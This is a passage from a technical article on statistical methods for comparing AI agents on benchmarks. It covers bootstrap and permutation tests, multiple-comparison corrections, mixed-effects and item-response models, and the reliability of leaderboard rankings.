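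These results don't transfer directly to evaluations with several runs per task, and Arawjo has not yet validated any method for those. An average of five pass-or-fail runs can take six values, so it behaves more like a continuous score than a single pass or fail does, and the smaller shortfall is probably the better guide. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks, so ten are too few to use it.

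### The pseudo-count bootstrap

Anglin found the same weakness in tests of text classifiers. When the true success rate was 95%, percentile bootstrap intervals contained it 66% of the time with 20 observations and 38% of the time with ten. Most of the intervals that missed it came from samples with no failures.

Anglin's remedy adds one made-up success and one made-up failure to the data before resampling. If an agent fails all ten of its tasks, the program draws 12 results at a time from 11 failures and one success. The percentile interval becomes 0% to 25%, close to the Wilson interval of 0% to 28%. In Anglin's simulations, this pseudo-count bootstrap had adequate coverage at every sample size and success rate. Adding two successes and two failures overcorrected, and coverage fell to 25% for some small samples with high success rates.

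For nested data, Anglin adds a made-up group of one success and one failure. Each group in the simulation was a person who had written several texts, which corresponds to a task with several runs. The true average was 90% and the intraclass correlation was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, resampling only people gave 91.7% coverage, and resampling people and then texts gave 94.7%. With about three texts per person, resampling only people gave close to 95% coverage, while resampling both levels gave intervals that were too wide.

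Double counting helps explain the difference. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, it makes the standard error about 22% too large for three texts per person and 11% too large for 30. With 30 texts, the extra width roughly offset the bootstrap's other errors in a small, lopsided sample. Agents usually have much higher intraclass correlations. For Agent A's score, with a correlation of 0.73 and five runs per task, double counting adds only about 3% to the width, so the choice between the two versions hardly matters.

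### When to use the bootstrap

The advice from Meta and from Arawjo conflicts less than it seems to, because it addresses different kinds of data. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta have 387 scenarios with several layers of variation, and treating their runs as independent would be a far larger error than any flaw in the bootstrap. Arawjo considers a few dozen items with one run each, where simple and accurate formulas exist. Most agentic evaluations have as few tasks as Arawjo's simulations but repeated runs like Meta's. For a plain success rate or a difference between two, a t interval or an adapted Wilson interval accounts for the same structure as the bootstrap and adjusts better for small samples.

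The bootstrap is more useful when no formula is available, such as for a median over tasks, a ranking of several agents or an index that combines success with cost, because it only requires recalculating the score in each resample. For a claim about tasks in general, resampling whole tasks is the safer default, preferably with the wider percentiles. But Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap works poorly when a score depends on only a few observations, and says it may be better not to use it on the smallest samples.

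No version of the bootstrap can make up for tasks that nobody sampled. In the example, A leads by 20 points in pass^5, the probability that five runs all succeed. This lead comes entirely from tasks 3 and 4, and the agents tie on the other eight. Resampling tasks gives an interval of 0 to 50 points, and B never leads in a resample because it leads on none of the ten tasks. The t interval runs from −10 to 50, which at least allows for tasks where B leads. If such tasks made up 5% of the population, 60% of ten-task evaluations would include none of them, and 10,000 resamples would not reveal that they were missing.

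## Significance tests for two agents and for many

Bowyer and colleagues explain that a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality exactly when the matching 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The t interval for A's lead runs from −7 to 47 points, which includes zero, so the paired t test gives a p-value above 0.05. This equivalence also means that tests relying on the normal approximation fail in small samples for the same reasons as the intervals. Some tests avoid the approximation by counting possible outcomes directly.

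### Reading a p-value

The paired t test gave a p-value of 0.13 for A's 20-point lead. If the agents were equally good on tasks of this kind, and the test's other assumptions held, one agent or the other would have a lead at least this large, relative to its standard error, in 13% of evaluations with ten new tasks. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's view that a p-value is not the probability that chance alone produced the data, and that a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, is only weak evidence.

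Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value can mean that any one of the test's assumptions is wrong, not just the hypothesis. In the example, treating all 100 runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.04, but the runs were not independent. Another assumption is that nobody chose the p-value for its size. An evaluator who tried several calculations and published only the 0.04 would violate that assumption too.

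Comparing two p-values is also misleading. Suppose a new scaffold raises an agent's score by 3 points on each of two benchmarks, with a standard error of 2 points on the first and 1 point on the second. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, as in Greenland and colleagues' example of two medical trials. Only the second result is significant, even though the two estimates are identical.

### The sign-flip test

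The paired t test assumes that the task differences are normally distributed, or that there are enough tasks for the mean difference to be nearly normal. The sign-flip permutation test requires neither. If A and B were interchangeable, A's lead of four successes on task 4 could just as easily have been B's. The analyst therefore reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

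In the example, the nonzero differences are 2, 4, 3, 3 and −2 successes, for a total of 10. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns. The total is 14 if all five are positive, and 10 if only one of the two 2s is negative. These three patterns and their mirror images are the only ones with totals of at least 10 or at most −10, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19.

Only the five untied tasks affect this result, because changing the sign of a zero difference has no effect. Including the five tied tasks would turn 6 of 32 patterns into 192 of 1,024, which is the same share. The ties contain no evidence about which agent is better, but they do affect the size of A's lead, which is 20 points over all ten tasks and 40 points over the five untied ones.

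With five informative tasks, the test can't reach significance. Even if A had won all five, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six informative tasks, and with exactly six, all must favor the same agent. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) omits significance tests on one benchmark because each method had only four or five runs there, too few to reach significance.

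The test works for any score that an analyst can recalculate after swapping the agents' labels. A also leads by 20 points in pass^5, but that lead comes from only two tasks. Two of the four possible sign patterns are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.5.

The sign-flip test assumes that observations are independent and that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no effect. *Permutation tests for experimental data* explains the symmetry assumption, which fails if A is slightly better on most tasks and B is much better on a few, even when their averages are equal. In simulations with skewed data, *Multi-level block permutation* found that sign flipping generally gave too few false positives, which is the safer error, as long as the observations were independent.

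The second assumption is independence, and violating it is more dangerous than violating the first. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* criticizes researchers who flip the signs of differences from overlapping splits of one dataset. These differences are not independent, so the test gives too many false positives. Tasks from one codebase can cause the same problem.

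The solution is to flip whole families of tasks. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 136 tasks, grouped into 14 families, in which an agent must turn application code into a running system. It tested seven models in the same scaffold, once per task. Gemini-3.6-Flash solved the most tasks, 102, but its lead of three over Claude-Sonnet-5 had a p-value of 0.59. Its lead over the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had a p-value of 0.0015.

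Flipping signs by family makes the evidence in the invented example even weaker. If the ten tasks came from the five codebases described earlier, the family totals would be 0, 6, −2, 6 and 0. Four of the eight sign patterns for the nonzero totals are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value would be 0.5.

### The sign test, Wilcoxon's test and McNemar's test

The sign test needs no assumption about symmetry, but it uses only the direction of each difference, not its size. Agent A wins four of the five informative tasks, and 12 of the 32 patterns are at least that lopsided, so the p-value is 0.375.

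For the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the analyst drops the ties, ranks the remaining differences by absolute size and applies the sign-flip procedure to the ranks. An unusually large difference therefore counts for less than in the sign-flip test on the original values. Wilcoxon's test also requires symmetry if it is used to test the average difference. In the example, the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, and the p-value is again 0.19.

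When each agent has only one run per task, the difference on each task is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. It assumes that the disagreements are independent and that, if the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to favor either one, like a fair coin toss. Suppose that, out of 50 tasks, A alone solves eight and B alone solves three. The probability that 11 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 is 0.23. This probability would be the same with 500 tasks and the same 11 disagreements.

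This exact version tends to give p-values that are too large, because the number of disagreements that favor A can only be a whole number. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value here to 0.15. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and preferred the mid-p to the exact one.

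McNemar's test applies only to tasks that both agents attempted. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that 21.4% of one agent's answers were acceptable under experts' criteria, compared with 9.5% for each of two others, but finds no significant difference on the 70 prompts with grades for all three. It also reports that the disagreements between each pair of agents were evenly split. If so, all three had the same acceptance rate on those 70 prompts, and the 12-point gap must come from prompts outside that set.

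Arawjo compared these tests in simulations with 20 to 100 items and one run per item. The table shows how often each test found a difference that didn't exist, which should be at most 5% of the time, and how often it found a real difference of small to moderate size.

| Test | Pass or fail: false positives | Pass or fail: real differences found | Continuous score: false positives | Continuous score: real differences found |
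|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t | 2.8 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 54.2 |
| Wilcoxon | 2.7 | 35.4 | 4.8 | 53.7 |
| Sign-flip | 1.0 | 28.4 | 4.8 | 54.1 |
| Sign test | 1.0 | 28.4 | 3.2 | 43.9 |
| McNemar, exact | 1.0 | 28.4 | – | – |
| McNemar, mid-p | 1.9 | 33.2 | – | – |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.9 | 37.0 | 6.6 | 58.1 |

For pass-or-fail results, the sign-flip test, the sign test and the exact McNemar test are the same test. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version instead. The Wilcoxon test detected slightly more real differences, but its results disagreed with the recommended Bonett-Price interval about three times as often.

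For continuous scores and ratings, Arawjo recommends Wilcoxon's test, mainly because it is familiar and a little more cautious in small samples. The t, Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests performed almost equally well on continuous scores, so the choice hardly matters there. Any of the three is also reasonable for averages over several runs per task, if there are at least 20 tasks.

### Shuffling runs within tasks

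All the tests so far treat the tasks as a sample. To test a claim about these ten tasks alone, the analyst can shuffle runs instead. On each task, the program pools the ten runs, assigns five at random to each agent and recalculates the total difference. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, the null hypothesis and assumptions about which observations are interchangeable determine what an analyst may shuffle. Here the null hypothesis is that both agents have the same success probability on every task.

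Counting all possible assignments for the example gives a p-value of 0.011. Task 5, where both agents succeeded four times out of five, now affects the result because shuffling its two failures can change the difference.

| Test of A's 20-point lead | Claim | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t | Tasks like these | 0.13 |
| Sign-flip | Tasks like these | 0.19 |
| Wilcoxon | Tasks like these | 0.19 |
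| Sign test | Tasks like these | 0.375 |
| Sign-flip by codebase | Codebases like these | 0.50 |
| Shuffling runs within tasks | These ten tasks | 0.011 |

The fixed-task standard error gave an even smaller p-value, 0.001. The p-values differ because shuffling mixes the two agents' runs. On task 4, for example, A always succeeded and B succeeded once, so the pooled success rate is 60%. Random assignments from this pool vary more than new runs of either agent would.

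*Assessing Statistical Significance in Microarray Experiments Using the Distance Between Microarrays* warns that permutation tests generally test whether two whole distributions are equal, not just their averages. Two agents could have equal averages over the ten tasks but be good at different ones. The null hypothesis would then be false even though neither agent was better overall. In this case, the extra variation from pooling makes a significant difference in the averages less likely.

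### Overlapping intervals

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, because checking for overlap is too strict a test. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, but a difference of 2.77 is enough for significance at the 5% level. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of this problem in ecology, found that intervals for two samples from the same population failed to overlap only about 0.5% of the time, a tenth of the false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level.

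Comparing two agents' separate confidence intervals can be even more misleading when both agents attempt the same tasks. Suppose A solves 31 of 50 tasks and B solves 25, all of which A also solves. Their Wilson intervals are 48% to 74% and 37% to 63%, so each contains the other agent's score. But their results differ on six tasks, and A solves all six, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.03. The separate intervals include variation from the task difficulty both agents share, which the paired test removes.

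### Showing that two agents are about equally good

A non-significant difference, such as A's 20-point lead, doesn't show that two agents are equally good. Greenland and colleagues note that the data are always most compatible with a true difference equal to the observed one, which here is 20 points, not zero.

Someone who wants to replace an agent with a cheaper one may need positive evidence that the two perform about equally well, which equivalence testing can provide. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as 5 points. One test must then reject the hypothesis that agent A is better by 5 points or more, and another must reject the hypothesis that agent B is. If both are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence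 interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5 points. If the evaluator only needs to show that the cheaper agent is not worse by more than the margin, the test for a loss is enough.

The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can always pick one just wide enough to contain the interval.

Small evaluations rarely pass an equivalence test. In the example, the agents tie on pass@5, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −27 to 27 points. Showing equivalence within 5 points would require a standard error of about 3 points or less, even if the observed difference were zero.

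### Corrections for many comparisons

Ten agents make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level will produce 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false positives on average. The probability of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, is about 63% when the agents' scores are equally noisy. It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each agent appears in nine pairs.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive in 19% of simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests. In real results from six small models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards.

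The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 45 pairs needs a p-value of at most 0.0011. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's method and never finds fewer differences.

Shaffer's method also uses the fact that some combinations of equalities are impossible. If agents A and B differ, a third agent C can't be equal to both. Suppose three agents have pairwise p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04. Under Holm's method, the first is below its threshold of 0.017 but the second is above its threshold of 0.025, so only the first pair is significant. But once one pair differs, at most one of the other two pairs can be equal. Shaffer's method therefore compares both remaining p-values with 0.05, and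 all three pairs are significant. With ten agents, the threshold after the first significant pair is 0.05/36 instead of Holm's 0.05/44.

The Romano-Wolf method accounts for the correlation between the tests. The analyst resamples whole tasks, keeping all agents' results on each task together, and shifts the differences so that every pair's true difference is zero. Each resample yields one number, the largest difference over all pairs, measured in standard errors. A pair is significant if its observed difference, in the same units, exceeds 95% of these maxima. The analyst then removes the significant pairs and repeats the procedure with the rest, whose maxima tend to be smaller.

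Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer. In samples of ten pass-or-fail items from real benchmarks, Romano-Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 7.8%. Shaffer's method is also safer if any agent has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. For intervals, Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction, which widens them so that all of them contain their true differences in about 95% of evaluations. With 45 pairs, each pair gets a 99.89% interval.

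The choice between these corrections makes little difference. In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores, Bonferroni's method separated the best option from all others 39% of the time, Holm's 41%, and the Shaffer and Romano-Wolf methods 42%. On pass-or-fail results, an older procedure, the Friedman test followed by Nemenyi's comparisons, separated the best option only 8% of the time, compared with 23% for the Shaffer and Romano-Wolf methods.

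The number of tasks is a more serious limit. With ten tasks, the smallest possible p-value in a sign-flip test is 2/1,024, or 0.002, even if one agent wins every task. This is above the corrected threshold of 0.0011 for ten agents, so no pair could differ significantly. Ding and colleagues' benchmark has enough families to avoid this problem. They report uncorrected p-values for seven models, but the 0.0015 for the leader against Flash-Lite is still below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0024 for 21 pairs.

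Evaluators can reduce the correction by planning fewer comparisons. Comparing nine new agents only with an existing one takes nine tests instead of the 45 needed to compare all ten with each other. Evaluators have to choose the comparisons in advance and, as Wasserstein and Lazar advise, disclose how many hypotheses they explored. Some statisticians argue that hierarchical models make such corrections unnecessary.

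### Groups of agents and the winner's lead

After the corrected tests, an evaluator can replace exact ranks with groups in which no two agents differ significantly. Arawjo's software prints such groups as rank bands. The groups can overlap. For example, if A scores 70%, B 60% and C 50%, A may differ significantly from C while B differs significantly from neither, so B belongs to both the top and the bottom group. Agents in the same group may still differ in ability, because the tests only failed to find a significant difference between them.

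A ranking without groups doesn't show how often the wrong candidate comes first. Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support messages, using 120 messages, and then repeatedly drew 20 of those messages. In 43% of draws, the top-scoring prompt wasn't the one that scored highest on the full 120. Corrected comparisons were more cautious, ruling out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 messages but in 97% with 80.

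Even when the best agent comes first, its score is likely to be too high, because choosing the maximum favors agents that were lucky. Suppose an evaluator unknowingly tests ten copies of the same agent, running each once on the same 50 tasks, and each score has a standard deviation of 4.7 points from run noise. On average, the top copy will score about 7 points above the agent's true success rate on those tasks and lead the runner-up by 2.5 points. The same thing happens when a developer tries ten prompts or scaffolds and publishes the best result. The overestimate is smaller when the candidates differ in true success rate, because luck then has less influence on which one wins.

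Publishing only significant leads exaggerates them. With ten tasks and a standard error of 12 points, a lead must be at least 27 points to be significant in a paired t test. If agent A's true lead were 10 points, every significant lead measured in its favor would be at least 2.7 times the true one.

The remedy is to test the winner and the runner-up again and report only the new results. Repeating the same tasks removes the advantage of lucky runs, but the winner may also have benefited from tasks that happened to suit it. A claim about tasks in general therefore requires a second evaluation on new tasks.

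## Mixed-effects models and the reliability of agent rankings

The tests so far compare agents two at a time. A mixed-effects model describes all agents, tasks and runs in one equation and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in the results. It is called a "mixed model" below because "model" on its own means a language model.

### Building the equation

A success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so adding an agent effect to a task effect could produce impossible values. A logistic mixed model avoids this by adding effects on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. It is −1 for a probability of 27%, 0 for 50%, 1 for 73%, 2 for 88% and 3 for 95%.

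The simplest equation has one number, β_j, for each agent j. In the invented example, agent A's 62% is 0.49 on the log-odds scale and agent B's 42% is −0.32, so A leads by 0.81. These numbers are fixed effects, meaning the analyst estimates each one separately without assuming anything about how agents differ in general. Because the equation has no other terms, all 100 runs count as independent.

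The next term, u_i, is the easiness of task i. It is a random effect, meaning the analyst treats it as a draw from a distribution, usually normal with mean zero. The main quantity to estimate is the variance of this distribution, which describes how much tasks of this kind differ in easiness, including tasks outside the set.

With only these two terms, A's advantage would have to be the same 0.81 or so on every task. In the example, A won by five successes to one on task 4 and lost by two on task 8. The agent-by-task interaction v_ij, a random effect for each combination of agent and task, allows for this:

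$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_j+u_i+v_{ij},\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2),\quad v_{ij}\sim N(0,\sigma_v^2).$$

Whether an effect should be fixed or random depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompts as random, because its conclusions should cover other items and prompts that might have been drawn. It treats models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose them on purpose and don't want to generalize to other models.

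Agents and tasks are crossed if every agent attempts every task. If each task belongs to only one codebase, tasks are nested in codebases, and the equation needs another random effect for the codebase. Mixed models can handle both structures at once. According to *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), researchers who study language processing used to run one analysis for the people in an experiment and another for the words, before a single mixed model replaced both.

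### Leaving out the interaction

A mixed model without the agent-by-task interaction can make a difference between agents look far too certain. A linear mixed model, which uses success rates instead of log-odds, has simple, exact solutions when every agent has the same number of runs. With only agent and task terms in this model, A's 20-point lead has a standard error of 7.0 points and a p-value of 0.005. Adding the interaction raises the standard error to 11.9 points and the p-value to 0.13, the same p-value as in the paired t test.

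The smaller standard error is close to the 6.2-point standard error for a claim about these ten tasks alone, even though the equation treats the tasks as random. The task term covers only the difficulty that both agents share. Without a term for how A's advantage varies across tasks, the model counts five runs on task 4 as five independent pieces of evidence that A is better in general.

More runs make this error worse. In simulations of a similar omission, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports that the false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level rose from 7% with 4 repetitions to 20% with 16. The rate stayed between 5% and 6% when the model included all the random effects.

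The same problem may affect a published comparison of AI and human reviewers of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046 when the analysis compared averages for each reviewed paper, and below 0.001 in a logistic mixed model of individual review comments. The study attributes the change to greater statistical power. But its equation has a random effect for the reviewed paper and none for the combination of reviewer and paper. That omission would also make the p-value too small, so the result from per-paper averages is safer.

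Adding every possible random effect isn't a good idea either. According to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes Beyond Central*, a study of eye movements, unnecessary terms can reduce statistical power or prevent the software from finding a solution. An analyst who has to simplify the mixed-effects model should remove other terms first and keep the agent-by-task interaction.

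With one run per agent and task, the analyst can't separate the agent-by-task interaction from run noise. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in 54 languages, leaves out its highest-order interaction for this reason. In a linear mixed model of two agents, leaving out the interaction does no harm, because the noise term then includes it and the standard error is the same as in a paired comparison.

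### Converting back to success rates

The size of a log-odds difference in percentage points depends on the starting success rate. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, from 10% to 23%, or from 95% to 98%. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) reports a difference of 5.19 between two kinds of question, so the odds of a correct answer were about 180 times as high for one kind as for the other. That ratio would raise a success rate from 50% to 99.4%, or from 90% to 99.9%.

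Converting an agent's effect, β_j, to a probability gives its success rate on a task of typical difficulty, which usually differs from its average over all tasks. Suppose task difficulty has a standard deviation of 2.4 on the log-odds scale, about what Hardy and colleagues estimate for tasks within a benchmark. Two agents with effects of 0 and 1 would succeed on 50% and 73% of runs on a typical task. Averaged over all tasks, their rates are 50% and 63%. The lead shrinks from 23 points to 13 because on many tasks both agents nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

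To report a difference in pass@1 between two agents, the analyst has to calculate each agent's success probability on many tasks drawn from the estimated distribution, average those probabilities, and subtract one agent's average from the other's. Repeating this calculation across plausible values of the model's parameters gives an interval for the difference in percentage points.

### Item-response models

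Designers of school and university tests have long used a closely related equation. In the Rasch model, the simplest item-response model, each test-taker has an ability θ_j, each question has a difficulty b_i, and the probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}.$$

This model is the logistic mixed model without the interaction, where β_j is the agent's ability and −u_i is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds on it half the time. METR's time-horizon estimates use a similar curve but replace the estimated difficulty with the time the task takes people.

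Estimating ability and difficulty together helps when agents have attempted different tasks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that a task's average failure rate is a poor measure of its difficulty because the rate also depends on the ability of the models tested. A task that only weak agents attempted will look harder than it is.

When every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks agents in the same order as their pass@1 scores. This is the case for *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark that has results for 250 tasks with four attempts per agent. The model also estimates the difficulty of each task. Sixty-six tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability (95% interval 48 to 78), so the benchmark can still measure better agents.

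Difficulty estimates can also expose problems with a benchmark. NIST fitted logistic mixed models to the results of 22 language models and found that the estimated difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science test, had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. The mixed models also gave narrower intervals for accuracy on similar questions than simple averages did, but this extra precision is real only if the models' additional assumptions are roughly correct.

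"Ability" and "difficulty" are names for everything the equation attributes to the agent and the task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that estimated difficulty can include how strictly the task is graded or whether it is feasible at all, and that estimated ability can include the quality of the scaffold and its tools.

### Failures with small data

To estimate the variance of a random effect, the software essentially takes the observed variation and subtracts the part expected from noise. In a small sample, the observed variation can be smaller than the expected noise. Since a variance can't be negative, the software then reports zero, a result statisticians call a singular fit.

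Hardy and colleagues found many such zeros when they fitted ordinary logistic mixed models to the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The task-by-model interaction was estimated as zero on five of them. On AssistantBench and on USACO, the set of programming problems, the estimated differences between models and between scaffolds were also zero. An estimate of zero doesn't show that an effect is absent, but later calculations treat the effect as absent, so estimating the interaction as zero has the same consequence as leaving it out of the model.

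If each task has a fixed effect, the best difficulty estimate is infinite for any task that every agent always solves or always fails, because no finite difficulty fits the results quite as well. In the example, this affects tasks 1 and 2, which both agents solved every time, and tasks 9 and 10, which neither agent ever solved. A random effect keeps the estimates finite by assuming that difficulties follow a normal distribution. The estimated difficulty of tasks 9 and 10 then depends heavily on that assumption, because the data show only that they are hard for these agents. The same problem arises when estimating the ability of an agent that solves every task.

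Scaffolds are usually the factor with the fewest levels, since most benchmarks on the leaderboard have only two. Even if an evaluator knew the effects of two scaffolds exactly, a 95% interval for the standard deviation among scaffolds in general would run from about 0.4 to 32 times the observed value. With ten scaffolds, it would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, compared fixed and random effects for data with few groups. They simulated the heights of plants on two to eight mountains and estimated the effect of temperature. They recommend starting with a mixed model, however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects if the fit is singular. They note that the recommended minimum number of groups varies by field, from five or eight in ecology to 30 or 50 in sociology, and found no systematic analysis behind these numbers.

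When comparing agents, it is reasonable to treat two scaffolds as fixed effects, but the conclusion then covers only those two. Fixed effects don't work when the goal is to estimate the variance among scaffolds. Pooling several benchmarks that share models and scaffolds provides more data. A Bayesian analysis can also use a prior to prevent variance estimates of exactly zero, and it shows how uncertain the variance is. If the question is only whether A beats B, the paired t test needs no mixed model and includes the interaction automatically.

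### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to find out how far a test score depends on circumstances such as the choice of questions or examiners. The analyst first decides what the test should rank, then uses a mixed model to split the variation into differences between those objects and everything else that could change their order. The result is a reliability between 0 and 1. If each model attempts the same N tasks in the same S scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

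$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{task}}}{N}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}}{S}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NS}}.$$

The evaluator can reduce each source of error only by adding more of whatever causes it. Differences in task difficulty don't add to the error in the ranking, because a hard task lowers every model's score and leaves the order unchanged. Neither does a scaffold that helps every model equally. The residual variance is π²/3, or about 3.29, which is the variance of the noise implied by a logistic model, and it includes run noise.

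Suppose the variance between models is 1, the model-by-task variance is 1 and the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.5. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033), or 0.77.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

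Most of the error comes from the small number of scaffolds, so even unlimited tasks would hardly improve the ranking. Halving the tasks and doubling the scaffolds keeps the number of runs the same and gives a more reliable ranking than unlimited tasks in two scaffolds.

If all the effects are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.77 means that the evaluation puts two randomly chosen models in the right order 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If the models were more alike, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the same 50 tasks and two scaffolds would give a reliability of only 0.45.

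When evaluators rank complete agents, they want to measure differences between scaffolds too. The scaffold variance and the model-by-scaffold variance therefore belong in the numerator of the reliability coefficient, and the only remaining error is task-related. If the scaffold variance were 0.5 and the task-by-scaffold variance were 1, the reliability in this example would be 0.95 for agents, compared with 0.77 for models.

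### Reliability on 22 benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks, with 29,923 of the runs, came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and covered 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same model with different amounts of reasoning as separate models. The other 13 benchmarks came from the Harbor Index, a collection of hard tasks selected from many benchmarks. They were used to check the analysis that pools benchmarks. The table gives the results for the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

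| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
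| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. At a reliability of 0.148, the ranking would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 63% of the time. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on the airline part of τ-bench. The gain would be 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

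Kapoor and colleagues found that the best scaffold for Online-Mind2Web depended on the model. Hardy and colleagues calculated how well the model rankings from two scaffolds agree on the same tasks. This "inter-scaffold reliability" was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). The intervals don't overlap, which suggests that reliability is lower on Online-Mind2Web, but they are too wide to show precisely how much lower.

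The high reliabilities for agents also call for some caution, because they describe the ranking of agents that range from weak to strong, and neighbors in that ranking can still be too close to separate. With a reliability of 0.95, two agents whose true difference is a fifth of the standard deviation between agents would be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Some of the estimates also depend partly on the prior. On AssistantBench, the ordinary mixed model estimated zero variance between scaffolds, while the Bayesian one attributed 18% of all variation to them, which raises the estimated reliability of the agent ranking. With the ordinary estimates, the same formula gives about 0.82 instead of 0.935.

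For ranking models across many kinds of work, using several benchmarks is more effective than adding tasks to one. For the same number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for $8,144, 83% less than running everything. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the same model came first in only 83% of the draws.

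The estimates of the models' abilities had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models, and every interval for the improvement included zero.

All these figures measure the reliability of rankings. The scores themselves are less reliable, since an easier set of tasks or a better scaffold can raise every score without changing the order. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several. A safety policy that compares a model's score with a fixed threshold needs the score to be reliable, which a stable ranking doesn't ensure.

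### Are scaffolds a random sample?

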